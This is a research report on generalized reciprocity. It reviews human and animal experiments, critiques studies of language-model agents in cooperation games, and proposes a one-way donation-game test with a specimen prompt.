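These numbers can make the effect seem larger than it was. The odds of giving are the probability of giving divided by the probability of not giving. Multiplying them by seven raises a 50 percent probability of giving to 87.5 percent, but a 99 percent probability only to 99.9 percent. Most participants were probably closer to the extremes, because only 47 of the 327 people who played more than once ever changed their decision. Tsvetkova and Macy describe the change in the share of people giving as relatively small. Receiving several donated invitations had no more effect than receiving one.

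Seeing a few donations made seeds more generous, as imitation or norm learning would predict, but seeing many did not. Even within the lowest category, giving tended to fall as the number of donations seen rose from 0–25 to 26–50 to 51–75, although the trend was not significant. Simple imitation should have the opposite effect, since people would have more examples to copy. Tsvetkova and Macy suggest a bystander effect, in which people who see many others helping conclude that their own contribution isn't needed. The decline among seeds was not statistically significant either, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

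Invitees kept giving however many donations they had seen, and they differed significantly from the seeds (p = 0.049 for 76–150 donations and 0.019 for more). I think this is the best evidence for reciprocity in the experiment. In the simpler comparison, where nobody saw the list, invitees learned from the extra sentence both that someone had helped them and that people in this group donate, so norm learning could explain that result. Norm learning explains the difference less well among players who had seen over 75 donations, because both seeds and invitees knew by then that donating was common.

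The evidence is limited, though. Among players who had seen 75 donations or fewer, invitees were not detectably more generous than seeds. Receiving help affected generosity when people knew nothing else about the group and when they knew that a great many others were giving, but not when they knew of a smaller number. A test of agents could use both parts of the design by having B watch A help somebody else and varying how many such examples B sees.

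### Rats that pull for strangers

Animal experiments allow much tighter control over what B has done and seen. Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that moved a tray towards the cage. The tray delivered an oat flake to a rat in the next compartment and nothing to the rat that pulled. Each of 19 rats then received food on five consecutive days from a total of three partners who pulled for her. On the sixth day, she could pull for an unfamiliar rat. Each rat also went through the same procedure with partners who did not pull, and the order of the two conditions was randomized.

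The rats pulled for the stranger a median of 0.86 times a minute after being helped and 0.71 times after not being helped, an increase of 21 percent. The design rules out several other explanations:

- **A windfall.** The rats received eight oat flakes a day in both conditions. If the partner had not pulled, the experimenter removed the partner and then gave the rat her flakes.
- **Persistence in the rat's own moves.** The rats had no chance to pull during the five days, so they had no recent moves of their own to repeat. Most repeated games between language models lack this safeguard.
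- **General activity.** Being helped might have made the rats livelier, or keener on pulling sticks. So the experimenters also put each rat in the cage alone, where she pulled only 0.29 times a minute, with no difference between rats that had most recently been helped and rats that had not.
- **Livelier partners.** Helpful and unhelpful partners were about equally active, interacted with the rat about equally, and spent similar amounts of time near the stick.

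The check for general activity is easy to overlook in a test of agents. The equivalent check would let the agent make the helping move when nobody benefits. A raised rate there would suggest that the agent has come to favour the move itself rather than helping. In the rat experiment, this check was weaker than the main comparison because it compared ten rats with nine others instead of comparing each rat with herself.

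Rutte and Taborsky also argue against imitation. The rats already knew how to pull, a day passed between watching and pulling, and earlier research had not demonstrated imitation in rats. This makes it unlikely that the rats learned the action from their partners. But only the helped rats had watched a partner pull, eight times a day. An observer control, in which a rat watches one stranger pull for another, would have tested more directly whether seeing the action was enough to prompt it.

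*Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019) reviews experiments in which rats repaid the same partner with a different kind of help, returning food with grooming and grooming with food. This makes copying a less likely explanation, because an animal that merely repeated its partner's action would return the same kind of help. The corresponding control for an agent is to have C need a different kind of help from the kind A gave.

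Rats also help a known benefactor more than they help a stranger. In *The influence of social experience on cooperative behaviour of rats*, Rutte and Taborsky gave 14 rats the same amount of help from either one partner or several, then tested them with that one partner or with a new one. The rats pulled 1.07 times a minute for the partner who had helped them and 0.71 times for the new one. A general mood should affect pulling for both partners equally, so at least the extra pulling for the benefactor must have another cause.

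### Treats from a machine

Schmid and colleagues tested mood in rats by removing the helper. A remotely controlled dispenser gave each rat eight raisin halves on five days, with or without another rat in the next compartment. In the control conditions, the raisins went to the other compartment. On the sixth day, the rat could pull for an unfamiliar partner, as in the earlier experiments.

The treats did not significantly change how often the rats pulled, whether or not another rat had been present. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a good experience makes rats more helpful only if another rat's help caused it. Schweinfurth and Call likewise write that the rats' response is "not just the product of 'feeling good'".

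I find this less convincing than the researchers do. In both comparisons, the rats pulled slightly more after receiving treats, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include a 21 percent increase, which is the whole effect of being helped in the earlier experiment. No group in this experiment received the treats from a helpful stranger, so the conclusion rests on comparing a null result with a positive result from different rats years earlier. The rats were tested 24 hours after the treats, which matched the earlier experiments, but a good mood could have worn off by then, as the researchers acknowledge.

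The dispenser is nevertheless the cleanest windfall control in these studies, because the raisins clearly come from a machine rather than a partner. A better design would test the helper and the dispenser in the same experiment, with the same food and the same delay.

### Monkeys and four-year-olds

Leimgruber, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *Give What You Get*, looked for the simplest mechanism that could make someone pass on what they had received. They tested four capuchin monkeys and 31 four-year-old children with a two-lever apparatus. A monkey that pulled either lever got a grape. One lever also gave a grape to the monkey opposite, and the other gave that monkey a piece of spinach. Each child got four stickers either way and chose whether another child got four or one. The recipient then moved to the other side and chose for a third monkey or child, who had not seen the first choice.

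| | Passed on the good outcome after receiving it | Passed on the bad outcome after receiving it | Carry-over effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins (22 trials) | 80% | 75% | 55 points |
| Four-year-olds (48 trials) | 70% | 72% | 42 points |

The last column is calculated from the first two. A monkey that passed spinach along 75 percent of the time gave a grape the other 25 percent, and 80 − 25 = 55.

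These effects are several times larger than in Chuan and Zhang's games, but participants here gave up nothing by being generous (*c* = 0 in the donation game). Under Stanca's definition, the behaviour would not count as reciprocity. There was also no group that had received nothing, so we can't tell whether good treatment made the participants kinder or bad treatment made them meaner. The 22 trials came from only four monkeys, which makes them much weaker evidence than 22 trials from 22 monkeys.

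Leimgruber and colleagues argue that capuchins lack the understanding of other minds that gratitude requires, and that human norms can't explain the monkeys' behaviour. They propose a simple rule, "give what you get", under which an individual passes on whatever outcome it received. They don't rule out that basic good and bad feelings play a part.

This rule is hard to distinguish from partner-move copying, because everyone in the chain chose between the same two outcomes. The researchers varied which side of the apparatus held which outcome, much as one might shuffle the move labels in a prompt. This guards against a habit of pulling one particular lever, but not against reproducing the outcome. A carry-over effect of 50 points is therefore possible without gratitude, a norm, or any sacrifice by the helper, and tests of agents could have the same problem.

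### Whether helping out of a good mood counts as reciprocity

Biologists disagree about whether an animal shows generalized reciprocity if it helps strangers more after any pleasant event, including being helped.

On the broad definition, helping that results from a good mood counts as generalized reciprocity. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (2018) models each individual as having an internal cooperative state, which reflects its past experience and determines whether it helps. The paper cites both Isen's research on mood and Bartlett and DeSteno's on gratitude to support this mechanism. Rutte and Taborsky likewise present the study in which people found a coin in a telephone as a typical demonstration of generalized reciprocity in people. The mechanism is appealing because an animal doesn't need to remember who helped it, only to keep some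 lasting trace of having been treated well.

Carter (2014) defines generalized reciprocity narrowly, as "A helps B because A was helped". Schmid and colleagues call helping after any other good experience "unconditional prosociality". They argue on evolutionary grounds that if good moods were enough to make animals help, a companion could accept help from cheerful neighbours without ever giving any. This argument is about what natural selection favours, so it doesn't settle how people or language models behave.

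B's behaviour can meet the narrow definition even if being helped works by putting B in a good mood, as long as an equally good piece of luck has less effect. The definitions differ on which events must trigger the helping, which changes what a test must include.

| What made B more helpful to C | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| A helped B | counts | counts |
| B found a coin | counts | doesn't count, unless B thinks someone left it as a gift |
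| B watched a funny film | counts | doesn't count |
| B watched A help someone else | counts if it put B in a good mood | doesn't count |

Under the broad definition, mood is part of the effect being measured, so comparing helped and unhelped agents is enough if the experimenter can rule out copying. Under the narrow definition, mood is a rival explanation, and the test needs a group that gets the same benefit without a helper. Suppose B helps C in 45 percent of runs after A refused to help, in 60 percent after a lottery paid B the amount A would have given, and in 70 percent after A helped. A researcher using the broad definition could report an effect of up to 25 points. With the narrow one, they could report at most 10 and would still have to rule out copying and norm learning.

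From here on, this report uses "generalized reciprocity" in the narrow sense, which is more useful for language-model agents. Under the broad definition, an agent that became more generous after reading a cheerful news story would count as reciprocating, so a developer could no longer infer from the term that an agent responds to how others treat it.

The wording still doesn't settle the case where A helps B without choosing to. Carter's wording would cover B's response, but Stanca's would not, because it requires B to respond to A's intention. Researchers can report this case separately if they include a partner who has no choice, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

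## What experiments with language-model agents have reported

Only one published experiment, on GPT-4 in 2023, seems to have tested directly whether a language model passes a gift on to someone new. GPT-4 did pass gifts on, but a habit of splitting money evenly would have produced the same result. Later experiments also change the agent's partner, but each lacks something that a test of generalized reciprocity needs.

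### GPT-4 in the trust game

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, adapted the trust game that Dufwenberg and colleagues had run with people. Each sender has 10 points, and any points it gives are tripled before the responder receives them. As in the human experiment, the responder then gives points to either its own sender or the sender from another pair, depending on the version. GPT-4 played the responder, and the researchers randomly chose the amounts it received.

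GPT-4 gave about half a point for every point it received in both versions, with no significant difference between them. Leng and Yuan concluded that GPT-4 shows generalized reciprocity about as strongly as direct reciprocity. The figure for people in Melamed and colleagues' experiment was much lower, at 0.13.

The close match between the two versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main results were produced with the model's temperature set to zero. At that setting, the model picks the most likely next word almost every time, so repeated runs with the same amount are nearly identical. A significance test on those runs describes the habits of one model, as if one person had answered the same question many times.

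### What an even split predicts

Let *r* be the amount the responder receives. Leng and Yuan describe no starting money for the responder, so *r* is also everything GPT-4 held. An agent that simply splits what it holds with whoever is on the other side will pay:

payment = *r* / 2

This rule ignores where the money came from, but it still predicts the slope the researchers found, which was one half whether the payment went to the giver or to a third party. A responder that received nothing had nothing to give, so almost any rule except keeping everything would have produced a positive slope.

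Giving agents starting money would have helped a little. With 10 points of its own and a gift of 12, an agent that splits everything it holds gives 11, while one that passes on half the gift gives 6. But under both rules, the amount given still rises by half a point for each extra point received, so the experiment would also have needed a group that received the same points by chance.

A responder that wants equal outcomes may pay back a different amount from one that returns half of what it receives. Suppose the sender gives 5 points, which leaves the sender with 5 and the responder with 15. Paying back 5 would leave both with 10, while paying back half of the 15 would leave the sender with 12.5 and the responder with 7.5. GPT-4's average payments fit the halving rule better than the equal-outcomes rule.

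Other games in the same paper show how GPT-4 treated people who had done nothing for it. In these games, B chooses between two ways of dividing points with A. Depending on the game, A has had no choice, has kindly turned down an option that would have left B with nothing, or has done something the researchers class as misbehaviour.

| Generous choice open to B | A had no choice | A acted kindly | A misbehaved |
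|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A from 400 points to 750 at no cost | 87% | 47% | 33% |
| Raise A from 400 points to 750 at a cost of 25 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Split 800 points evenly instead of keeping them | 87% | 20% | 7% |

When GPT-4 divided 800 points with somebody who had given it nothing, it split them evenly 87 percent of the time. An even split is therefore a plausible default in the trust game too, although the 20 percent in the same row shows that GPT-4 did not always follow it.

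The table also provides evidence against reciprocity. If kindness had made GPT-4 more generous, the second column of percentages would be higher than the first, but it is lower in every row. (The paper's text gives different figures for two of these games, but they differ in the same direction.) Comparing only kind with unkind treatment would show a 13-point effect in two of the games, which might be mistaken for reciprocity. The percentages are consistent with 15 runs per game, so 13 points would be a difference of two runs. Leng and Yuan report that GPT-4 punished bad behaviour more reliably than it rewarded good behaviour. An agent that hardly rewards its own benefactor seems unlikely to reward strangers because of the benefactor's kindness.

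In a separate game, GPT-4 agents could pay 2 Swiss francs to give another player 4. They gave about 60 percent of the time when they started with 4 francs and nearly always when they started with 13. This suggests that having more money was enough to make GPT-4 give more, though this wealth effect isn't quite a windfall effect, because the agents had the money from the start.

### Why the model's reasons don't settle it

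Leng and Yuan asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning step by step before it answered, so that it would not pick a number and then invent a justification. They then had GPT-4 summarize these explanations as five motives and sort each explanation under one or more of them. Most fell under "trust and reciprocity" or "principle of fairness".

Those categories overlap, since the first is described as including returning points to maintain a sense of fairness, and the second as including a fair response to the sender's generosity. An agent that splits everything evenly would probably mention the sender too, because the prompt has just described the sender's gift. The same model also wrote the accounts, devised the categories and did the sorting, which makes the sorting harder to trust.

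Even a perfect classification would only show which reasons GPT-4 wrote down, not whether the gift changed what it paid.

Leng and Yuan name fairness as a main driver and contrast it with the gratitude that other researchers emphasize in people. They suspect that human raters rewarded fairness when OpenAI trained the model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) don't mention fairness when they cite the result in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* as a finding that GPT-4 exhibits upstream reciprocity.

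Vallinder and Hughes ran a donation game in which agents never met the same partner twice. Donors read what the recipient had recently given to others, so the game tests how reputation affects giving. The prompt printed in the paper states the donor's total wealth but not what anyone had given the donor, so past help could influence a donor only through that total.

### Neighbours who change every round

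Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment on humans, using language-model agents as the players. About 600 players are connected in a network, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with all of its neighbours at once, choosing either GREEN (cooperate) or BROWN (defect). For each neighbour, a player earns 7 if both cooperate, 10 if it defects and the neighbour cooperates, and nothing otherwise.

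Agents keep the same neighbours throughout in one condition, while in the other their connections change at random every round, following the same sequence as in the human experiment. The rewired network looks like a good setting for generalized reciprocity, because an agent has just seen the moves of its previous neighbours and its next choice affects different ones.

The researchers tried nine open models and chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its overall cooperation was closest to people's. They used a regular network, where everyone has about four neighbours, and an uneven one, where the number of neighbours ranges from 2 to 16.

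| | Cooperation, fixed neighbours | Cooperation, rewired | Rewired, after own cooperation | Rewired, after own defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, regular network | 29.1% | 23.8% | 18% | 26% |
| People, regular network | 36.8% | 29.2% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% | 42% | 33% |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 52% | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. Over many rounds, switches from cooperation to defection must be about as common as switches back. In the rewired regular network, Llama 4 repeated its last move 61 percent of the time, so it switched 39 percent of the time, 19.5 percent in each direction. It cooperated in 23.8 percent of rounds, so after cooperating it defected 82 percent of the time (19.5 / 23.8) and cooperated again 18 percent of the time.

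Rewiring lowered people's cooperation by about 8 points on both networks. Llama 4's cooperation fell by 5 points on one network and rose by 5 on the other.

The difference in the last two columns is much larger. People who had just cooperated were far more likely to cooperate again than people who had just defected. Some of that gap reflects steady differences between individuals, who varied about four times as much as the agents did on the regular network. On that network, Llama 4 was slightly less likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, so own-move persistence can't be assumed for every model.

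Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also measured how cooperation depended on the share of past neighbours who had cooperated. In most conditions the agents' response somewhat resembled people's but was often steeper. In the rewired regular network, the response was flatter after the agent itself had defected, and the agents' curve was on average only about 4 points from the human one, compared with 34 points after the agent had cooperated. On the uneven network, the corresponding gaps were 9 and 20 points.

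However, the printed prompts never mention the rewiring. After the first round, an agent receives a list of what "your neighbors" chose, its own last choice and payoff, and a request for its next move. According to the methods section, the prompt includes only the previous round, so an agent could not have noticed that its neighbours had changed. Nothing in the prompt indicated to Llama 4 that the listed choices came from anyone other than its current neighbours.

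This means the experiment can't test generalized reciprocity, because an agent can't treat somebody as a new partner without knowing that the partner is new. It does show what happens to a population when responses meant for one set of neighbours reach another. The printed prompts for later rounds also leave out the payoff table, so an agent with no memory of the first round would have seen colours and payoffs without the rule that connects them. That makes it harder to say that GREEN meant help.

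The analysis separates the agent's own last move from its neighbours' moves, so an agent repeating its own move can't be mistaken for one responding to its neighbours. Agents could still be copying their partners' moves, since GREEN means helping for everyone, or learning a norm.

### Unnamed partners from earlier games

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of earlier games without saying who had played them. Each group had five agents running the same small open model. In every episode, each pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some groups, two of the five agents had instructions to be "resilient cooperators", who keep cooperating and forgive an occasional defection. The other three had no such instructions.

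The researchers compared these ordinary agents with agents in groups that had no resilient cooperators. In a separate experiment, they measured direct reciprocity with scripted partners. Generous scripts began by cooperating and always cooperated after the agent did, while extortionate scripts began by defecting and returned cooperation only some of the time.

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous over extortionate partners | Change in ordinary agents' cooperation when two of five are resilient cooperators |
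|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −11.5 |

The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When resilient cooperators were present, the ordinary agents of these three models together cooperated 9 points more, while the ordinary agents of the other two models cooperated 10 points less.

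Direct reciprocity could explain this result for the reasoning models, although it looks like generosity spreading through a group. Two of each ordinary agent's four partners were resilient cooperators. If an ordinary agent cooperates 18 points more with those two and no more with anyone else, its average rises by 9 points. Direct reciprocity can easily produce an increase of that size, and the models that responded most to a generous partner were also the ones whose ordinary agents improved most. A better measure would be the opening move when two ordinary agents meet, after at least one of them has played a resilient cooperator.

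The paper is also unclear about what the agents could see. The main text describes counts of past moves that did not identify who made them, but the printed prompt lists every past round as a pair of moves, the agent's own and its co-player's, grouped by unnamed co-player. With only counts, agents could not repeat the last move from an earlier match, although they could still copy moves within the current one. The pairs would let them copy their own sequence of moves or a partner's.

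Hiding the names stops an agent from knowingly repaying a particular partner from an earlier episode. But each agent still meets the same four partners in every episode, and it could work out from the record that it is in a small group where favours are returned. Norm learning also remains possible whether or not the record includes names.

Jung and colleagues also tested adding one sentence to the prompt, reminding agents that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total score. This raised Qwen3-8B's extra cooperation with generous partners from 53 points to 80 but hardly changed Llama's. Measured reciprocity therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

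### Opening moves toward strangers

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, measured how often agents cooperate on their first move with an opponent they have never met. Six agents running the same model played a tournament in which each pair met at most once. In the first round of a match, the prompt called the opponent "unknown", so neither the opponent's reputation nor an earlier favour from it could influence the choice.

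The agent could read the record of its most recent match. It also had a strategic plan, which the same model wrote and revised in response to separate prompts showing all past matches. The tournaments had three formats, each run five times per model.

| First-move cooperation | Everyone plays for themselves | Two teams, playing only rivals | Two teams, playing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 27% | 26% | 39% |
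| Phi 4 | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Of the recent designs, Tonini and Galke's comes closest to a usable test, because the partner is new and the agent can see the earlier partner's moves. But they averaged the opening moves over every kind of earlier experience, so their table doesn't show whether agents opened more cooperatively after a cooperative opponent than after one that defected. Separating the same records by earlier opponent could show this, with each player's first match as a baseline because the player hasn't met anyone yet. In the format without teams, those first matches supply 30 of the 150 opening moves.

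The differences between the formats can be explained without generalized reciprocity. Depending on the format, the agents aimed for the highest personal score, the highest group score, or both. When agents played both teammates and members of other teams, an unknown opponent also had a two-in-five chance of being a teammate, which is a good reason to start by cooperating.

The prompts used the neutral names "action_a" and "action_b", which makes the model less likely to recognize a famous game. However, both players saw the same names in every match, so the design does not rule out either kind of copying. The plan also gave the agent a convenient place to write down a norm.

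In the shuffled-partner condition of Gao and Raffo's study, the agents knew that their opponent would change but had no record of how earlier opponents had treated them, so the condition cannot show paying forward. Phi Mini's cooperation rose from 28 percent with a fixed partner to 50 percent with shuffled ones, but help from an earlier partner cannot explain the increase.

### No direct test on recent models

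Searches of the preprint literature found no direct test of generalized reciprocity on a model released in 2025 or 2026, although one could exist elsewhere. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of it.

| Experiment | Does the agent know its partner is new? | Can it read how an earlier partner treated it? | Do the results compare better-treated with worse-treated agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
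| Leng and Yuan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the gift is all the agent has |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jung and colleagues | No, partners are unnamed and recur | Yes | No |
| Tonini and Galke | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gao and Raffo | Yes | No | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Only through its own wealth | No |

Research on more capable models has mostly concerned reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge other players' actions in three-player games. The models only approve or disapprove, and never have to give anything up. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes agents that change partners and gossip about each other. In one of its settings, five of the eight models never cooperated. A test needs a game in which the model's choices vary, because agents that always help or never help are uninformative.

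GPT-4's behaviour is a poor guide to these newer models. It did little to reward a kind partner in Leng and Yuan's games. By contrast, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 1.5 percent after its partner defected. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 77.5 and 2.8 percent. These figures measure responses to a current partner, so they don't show how the models would treat a new one.

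## Setting up a test in which the partner changes

The parts missing from the experiments on recent models aren't hard to add. The best game to start with is a one-way donation game, in which B decides whether to give to C and C has no move. The session ends after B's choice, so C can't return the favour or punish a refusal.

In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, B has to guess what C will do. If A's help makes B more optimistic about strangers, B may give to C because it expects C to give too. If B believes that C is a copy of the same model, it may reason that C will probably choose whatever B chooses, which makes giving look profitable. Neither motive applies in the one-way game, because C has no move. B also has no earlier moves of its own to repeat in that game.

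The prisoner's dilemma works better as a second game than as the first, but it does have advantages. Most published results on language models come from it, so new results are easier to compare with earlier ones. It also lets B act toward A, which an experimenter needs to study own-move persistence.

The prompt shouldn't tell B to earn as much as possible. Jung and colleagues told agents to maximize their total score, and a prompt in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* makes reward the agent's "sole objective". An agent that obeys such an instruction in a one-way donation game will never give, so its refusals would show only that it follows instructions.

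### Helped, refused, or no earlier partner

The earlier treatment has three versions: A helped B, A refused to help B, or B had no earlier partner. The experimenter assigns one at random to each run and writes A's move in advance, as part of a scripted history. The third version makes it possible to split the carry-over effect in two:

effect of help = P(B helps C | A helped B) − P(B helps C | no earlier partner)

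effect of refusal = P(B helps C | no earlier partner) − P(B helps C | A refused)

The effects of help and of refusal, each measured against runs with no earlier partner, add up to the carry-over effect. If an agent gives to its partner in 60 percent of runs after being helped by an earlier one, 55 percent with no earlier partner and 25 percent after being refused, its carry-over effect is 35 points. The refusal accounts for 30 of those points, so it would be misleading to describe the agent as passing kindness on.

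The version without an earlier partner needs as many runs as the other two, because both differences depend on it. In Jung and colleagues' reputation test, by contrast, only 10 of the 1,010 trials left out information about the other player.

Randomly mixing the treatments throughout the collection period prevents a model update from looking like a carry-over effect. Two of the six models in the full data of Han and colleagues had undated identifiers, which a provider can redirect to a newer version. If all the helped agents ran in one week and all the refused agents in the next, an update between them could look like an effect of the help. In an experiment with people, randomization balances differences such as personality and upbringing, which separate runs of the same prompt on the same model don't have.

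It doesn't equalize money, however, because A's help makes B richer, as it did in Chuan and Zhang's games. One solution is to vary B's starting amount so that B holds the same amount in every version when C arrives. But refusing to help somebody who already has plenty may seem less unkind. A few extra runs in which the refused B starts poor would show how much this matters.

### A specimen prompt

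The prompts below use this solution. Player K is the earlier partner (A), Player R is the new one (C), and the agent is B. Every run starts with the same instructions:

> You are taking part in a session with other players. All amounts are in tokens. In some stages, one player can pay tokens so that another player receives more. Each stage is explained when it begins.

One of three texts follows.

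*Helped:*

> Stage 1. You have 2 tokens. Your partner is Player K, who can pay 4 tokens so that you receive 8, or keep them. You have no decision to make. Player K paid 4 tokens and you received 8. You now have 10 tokens.

*Refused:*

> Stage 1. You have 10 tokens. Your partner is Player K, who can pay 4 tokens so that you receive 8, or keep them. You have no decision to make. Player K kept the tokens. You still have 10 tokens.

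*No earlier partner:*

> Stage 1. You have 10 tokens. You have no partner in this stage and no decision to make. You still have 10 tokens.

The last text is the same in every run, except that the version without an earlier partner leaves out both mentions of Player K:

> Stage 2. Player K has left and will not return. Your partner is now Player R, who has never met you or Player K and does not know what happened in Stage 1. Player R has 4 tokens. You can pay 4 tokens so that Player R receives 8, or keep them. Player R has no decision to make. The session ends after your choice. No player will be told what you chose, and Player R will not be told where any tokens came from. Answer with one word: PAY or KEEP.

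Player R starts with 4 tokens so that the gap between the two players is 6 whatever B does. If B keeps its money, B ends with 10 and R with 4. If B pays, B ends with 6 and R with 12. An agent that only wants outcomes to be as equal as possible therefore has no reason to prefer either choice. For other amounts, R's starting money should be B's holdings minus half of (*b* + *c*).

Both stages should arrive in a single message. If Stage 1 arrives separately, the agent will reply to it, perhaps by thanking Player K, and will then read its own reply before deciding about Player R. An experimenter who needs separate messages can insert the same neutral reply, such as "Ready", in every run.

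The prompts describe K's move and the agent's move in the same words, so they measure the carry-over effect without showing whether the agent is copying. Relabelling the actions can separate the carry-over effect from copying.

### Making the new partner new

The specimen states that Player K has left, that the new partner, Player R, has met neither K nor the agent, and that R knows nothing of Stage 1. If only the partner's name changed, an agent might take R for a teammate of K or expect K to come back.

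A prompt that describes a change of partner can easily make reputation a factor. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among agents, has one prompt for repeated play with the same players and another for "varying players". From the second, the agent also learns that players it meets later will see its move and may respond to it. This is appropriate for studying reputation, but in a test of generalized reciprocity it gives B a selfish reason to help.

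Such a reason can matter as much as the effect under test. When Jung and colleagues told agents that their choice would go on a public record, rather than that it was anonymous, cooperation rose by 11.6 points in reasoning models and 3.9 points in the others. In Chuan and Zhang's study, receiving a gift had an effect of about 9 points with money held constant. If agents found the promise of secrecy equally convincing after help and after refusal, this motive would largely cancel out when one condition is subtracted from the other. But an agent that has just been helped by a stranger may find it easier to imagine a community where good deeds become known.

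Jung and colleagues' anonymous version stated that the choice "will not be recorded". An agent has good reason to doubt this, since somebody is evidently collecting its answers. The specimen states only that no *player* will find out, which is more believable and covers the people whose opinion could affect B's earnings.

The experimenter also has to decide what kind of player C is. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told Llama 4 that its neighbours were humans, while many prompts leave this unspecified. Either choice is reasonable, but A and C should be the same kind of player. If A is a person and C is a program, the agent may treat C differently for that reason alone.

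### Checking what the agent understood

Participants misunderstand even simple games. Chuan and Zhang asked questions about the rules and paid a bonus for correct answers, yet only 140 of their 403 participants answered them all correctly on the first try. Their main results also held among those 140. Han and colleagues confirmed that the recorded penalties matched the moves in their games, but noted that this check didn't test whether the models understood the dilemma.

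For the specimen, these questions cover what matters:

- Which player, if any, paid tokens so that you received more?
- Who is your partner now, and has that player met you before?
- How many tokens will each of you have if you pay, and if you keep?
- Can Player R do anything that changes how many tokens you have?
- Which players will learn what you chose?

Asking the questions before the decision would draw attention to Player K's help and might give away the purpose of the test. Asking them afterwards avoids this, but the agent may then give answers that fit what it has just done. Language models allow a better method that isn't possible with people. The experimenter stops each run just before the decision and makes two copies of the context, then asks for the decision in one and puts the questions in the other, so the decision and the questioning can't influence each other.

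If the agent often gets a question wrong, the remedy is to rewrite the prompt and start again. Dropping only the runs with wrong answers is risky, because agents may make more mistakes in one treatment than in another, and the remaining runs would then no longer be comparable across treatments. Correct answers show that the agent can find the facts when asked, but they don't show that it used them when it decided.

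### Transcript, summary or fresh context

When Player R arrives, the agent may see a full transcript of Stage 1, a summary of it, or nothing. A full transcript is closest to how most agents work, so it is the right choice for predicting what a deployed agent will do. It also contains the most material for the agent to copy.

A neutral summary keeps the facts and removes most of the original wording. For the helped agent, it could read: "Earlier, Player K gave up 4 tokens, which added 8 to yours. You have 10 tokens." The experimenter should write it, since a summary by the model might call K generous in one run and not in the next. If the carry-over effect is large with the transcript but disappears with the summary, the agent was probably responding to the wording or the sequence of moves more than to the fact of being helped. It is less likely that the agent overlooked the one sentence about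 the help, and the comprehension questions can check for this.

In a fresh context, the agent is told only that it has 10 tokens and a partner called Player R. Agents that were helped earlier and agents that were refused then receive identical text, so the true carry-over effect is zero. The fresh context therefore can't provide evidence of reciprocity, but it can be used to check the experimental setup. A clear difference between the two groups would mean that information is leaking between stages, for example through a memory feature left on by mistake.

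An experimenter has to measure the effect of A's help separately for each format, because showing an agent any history can change how much it cooperates. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on a simulated plane, where they moved and played the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. The prompt listed up to three past encounters with each neighbour.

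| Past encounters shown per neighbour | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% |
| 1 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 7.8% |

Some of this decline comes from agents reacting to each other over 500 steps, so reading about one bad encounter would not by itself lower cooperation by 64 points. The decline also depended on the numerical personality scores in the prompt, and without them agents mostly kept cooperating. Still, comparing a helped agent that has a transcript with an unhelped agent in a fresh context would mix the effect of help with the effect of having a history.

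### Finding a cost at which the choice varies

An effect is hard to detect when an agent almost always or almost never gives, and both extremes are common. In the games Liu and colleagues studied, five of seven models cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma whenever they could see one or more past rounds. In the trust game with no history in view, none of the seven cooperated more than 14.5 percent of the time.

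Effects measured in percentage points shrink well before the rate of giving reaches its limit. If A's help multiplies the odds of giving by 1.5, a rate of 50 percent rises to 60, but a rate of 95 percent rises only to 96.6, a difference that would take a far larger experiment to detect.

A pilot can fix this by varying only the cost of helping, with no earlier partner. If the agent gives 95 percent of the time at a cost of 2 tokens, 60 percent at 4 and 10 percent at 6, the main experiment should use 4, because a rate between about 30 and 70 percent leaves room for giving to rise or fall. A's gift should stay the same throughout, because changing it would also change how kind A was. The final baseline should come from new runs, because a cost may look ideal in a small pilot partly by luck.

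Some models will give whatever the cost or not at all. Asking for a finer-grained answer may help, such as how many of 10 tokens to pass on, although this invites an even split. *CoopEval* has agents state a probability for each action, and a program then uses those probabilities to pick the move at random. This reveals small shifts that a yes-or-no answer would hide, but the stated probabilities may not match what the agent does when it has to choose. If none of these methods produces variation, the test couldn't measure an effect in this model, so the result doesn't show that there is no effect.

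An average cooperation rate can also fall in the middle of the range when no single condition's rate does. Han and colleagues' Qwen3 235B cooperated 43.5 percent of the time overall, but this averaged 7.2 percent among agents told to be cooperative and 79.8 percent among agents told to be selfish. The prompts describe a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suggest that this surprising reversal may have occurred because the model took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogator. The pilot therefore needs a separate baseline for every version of the prompt, and a plain description of payments is safer than a story.

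### Stakes, wording and language

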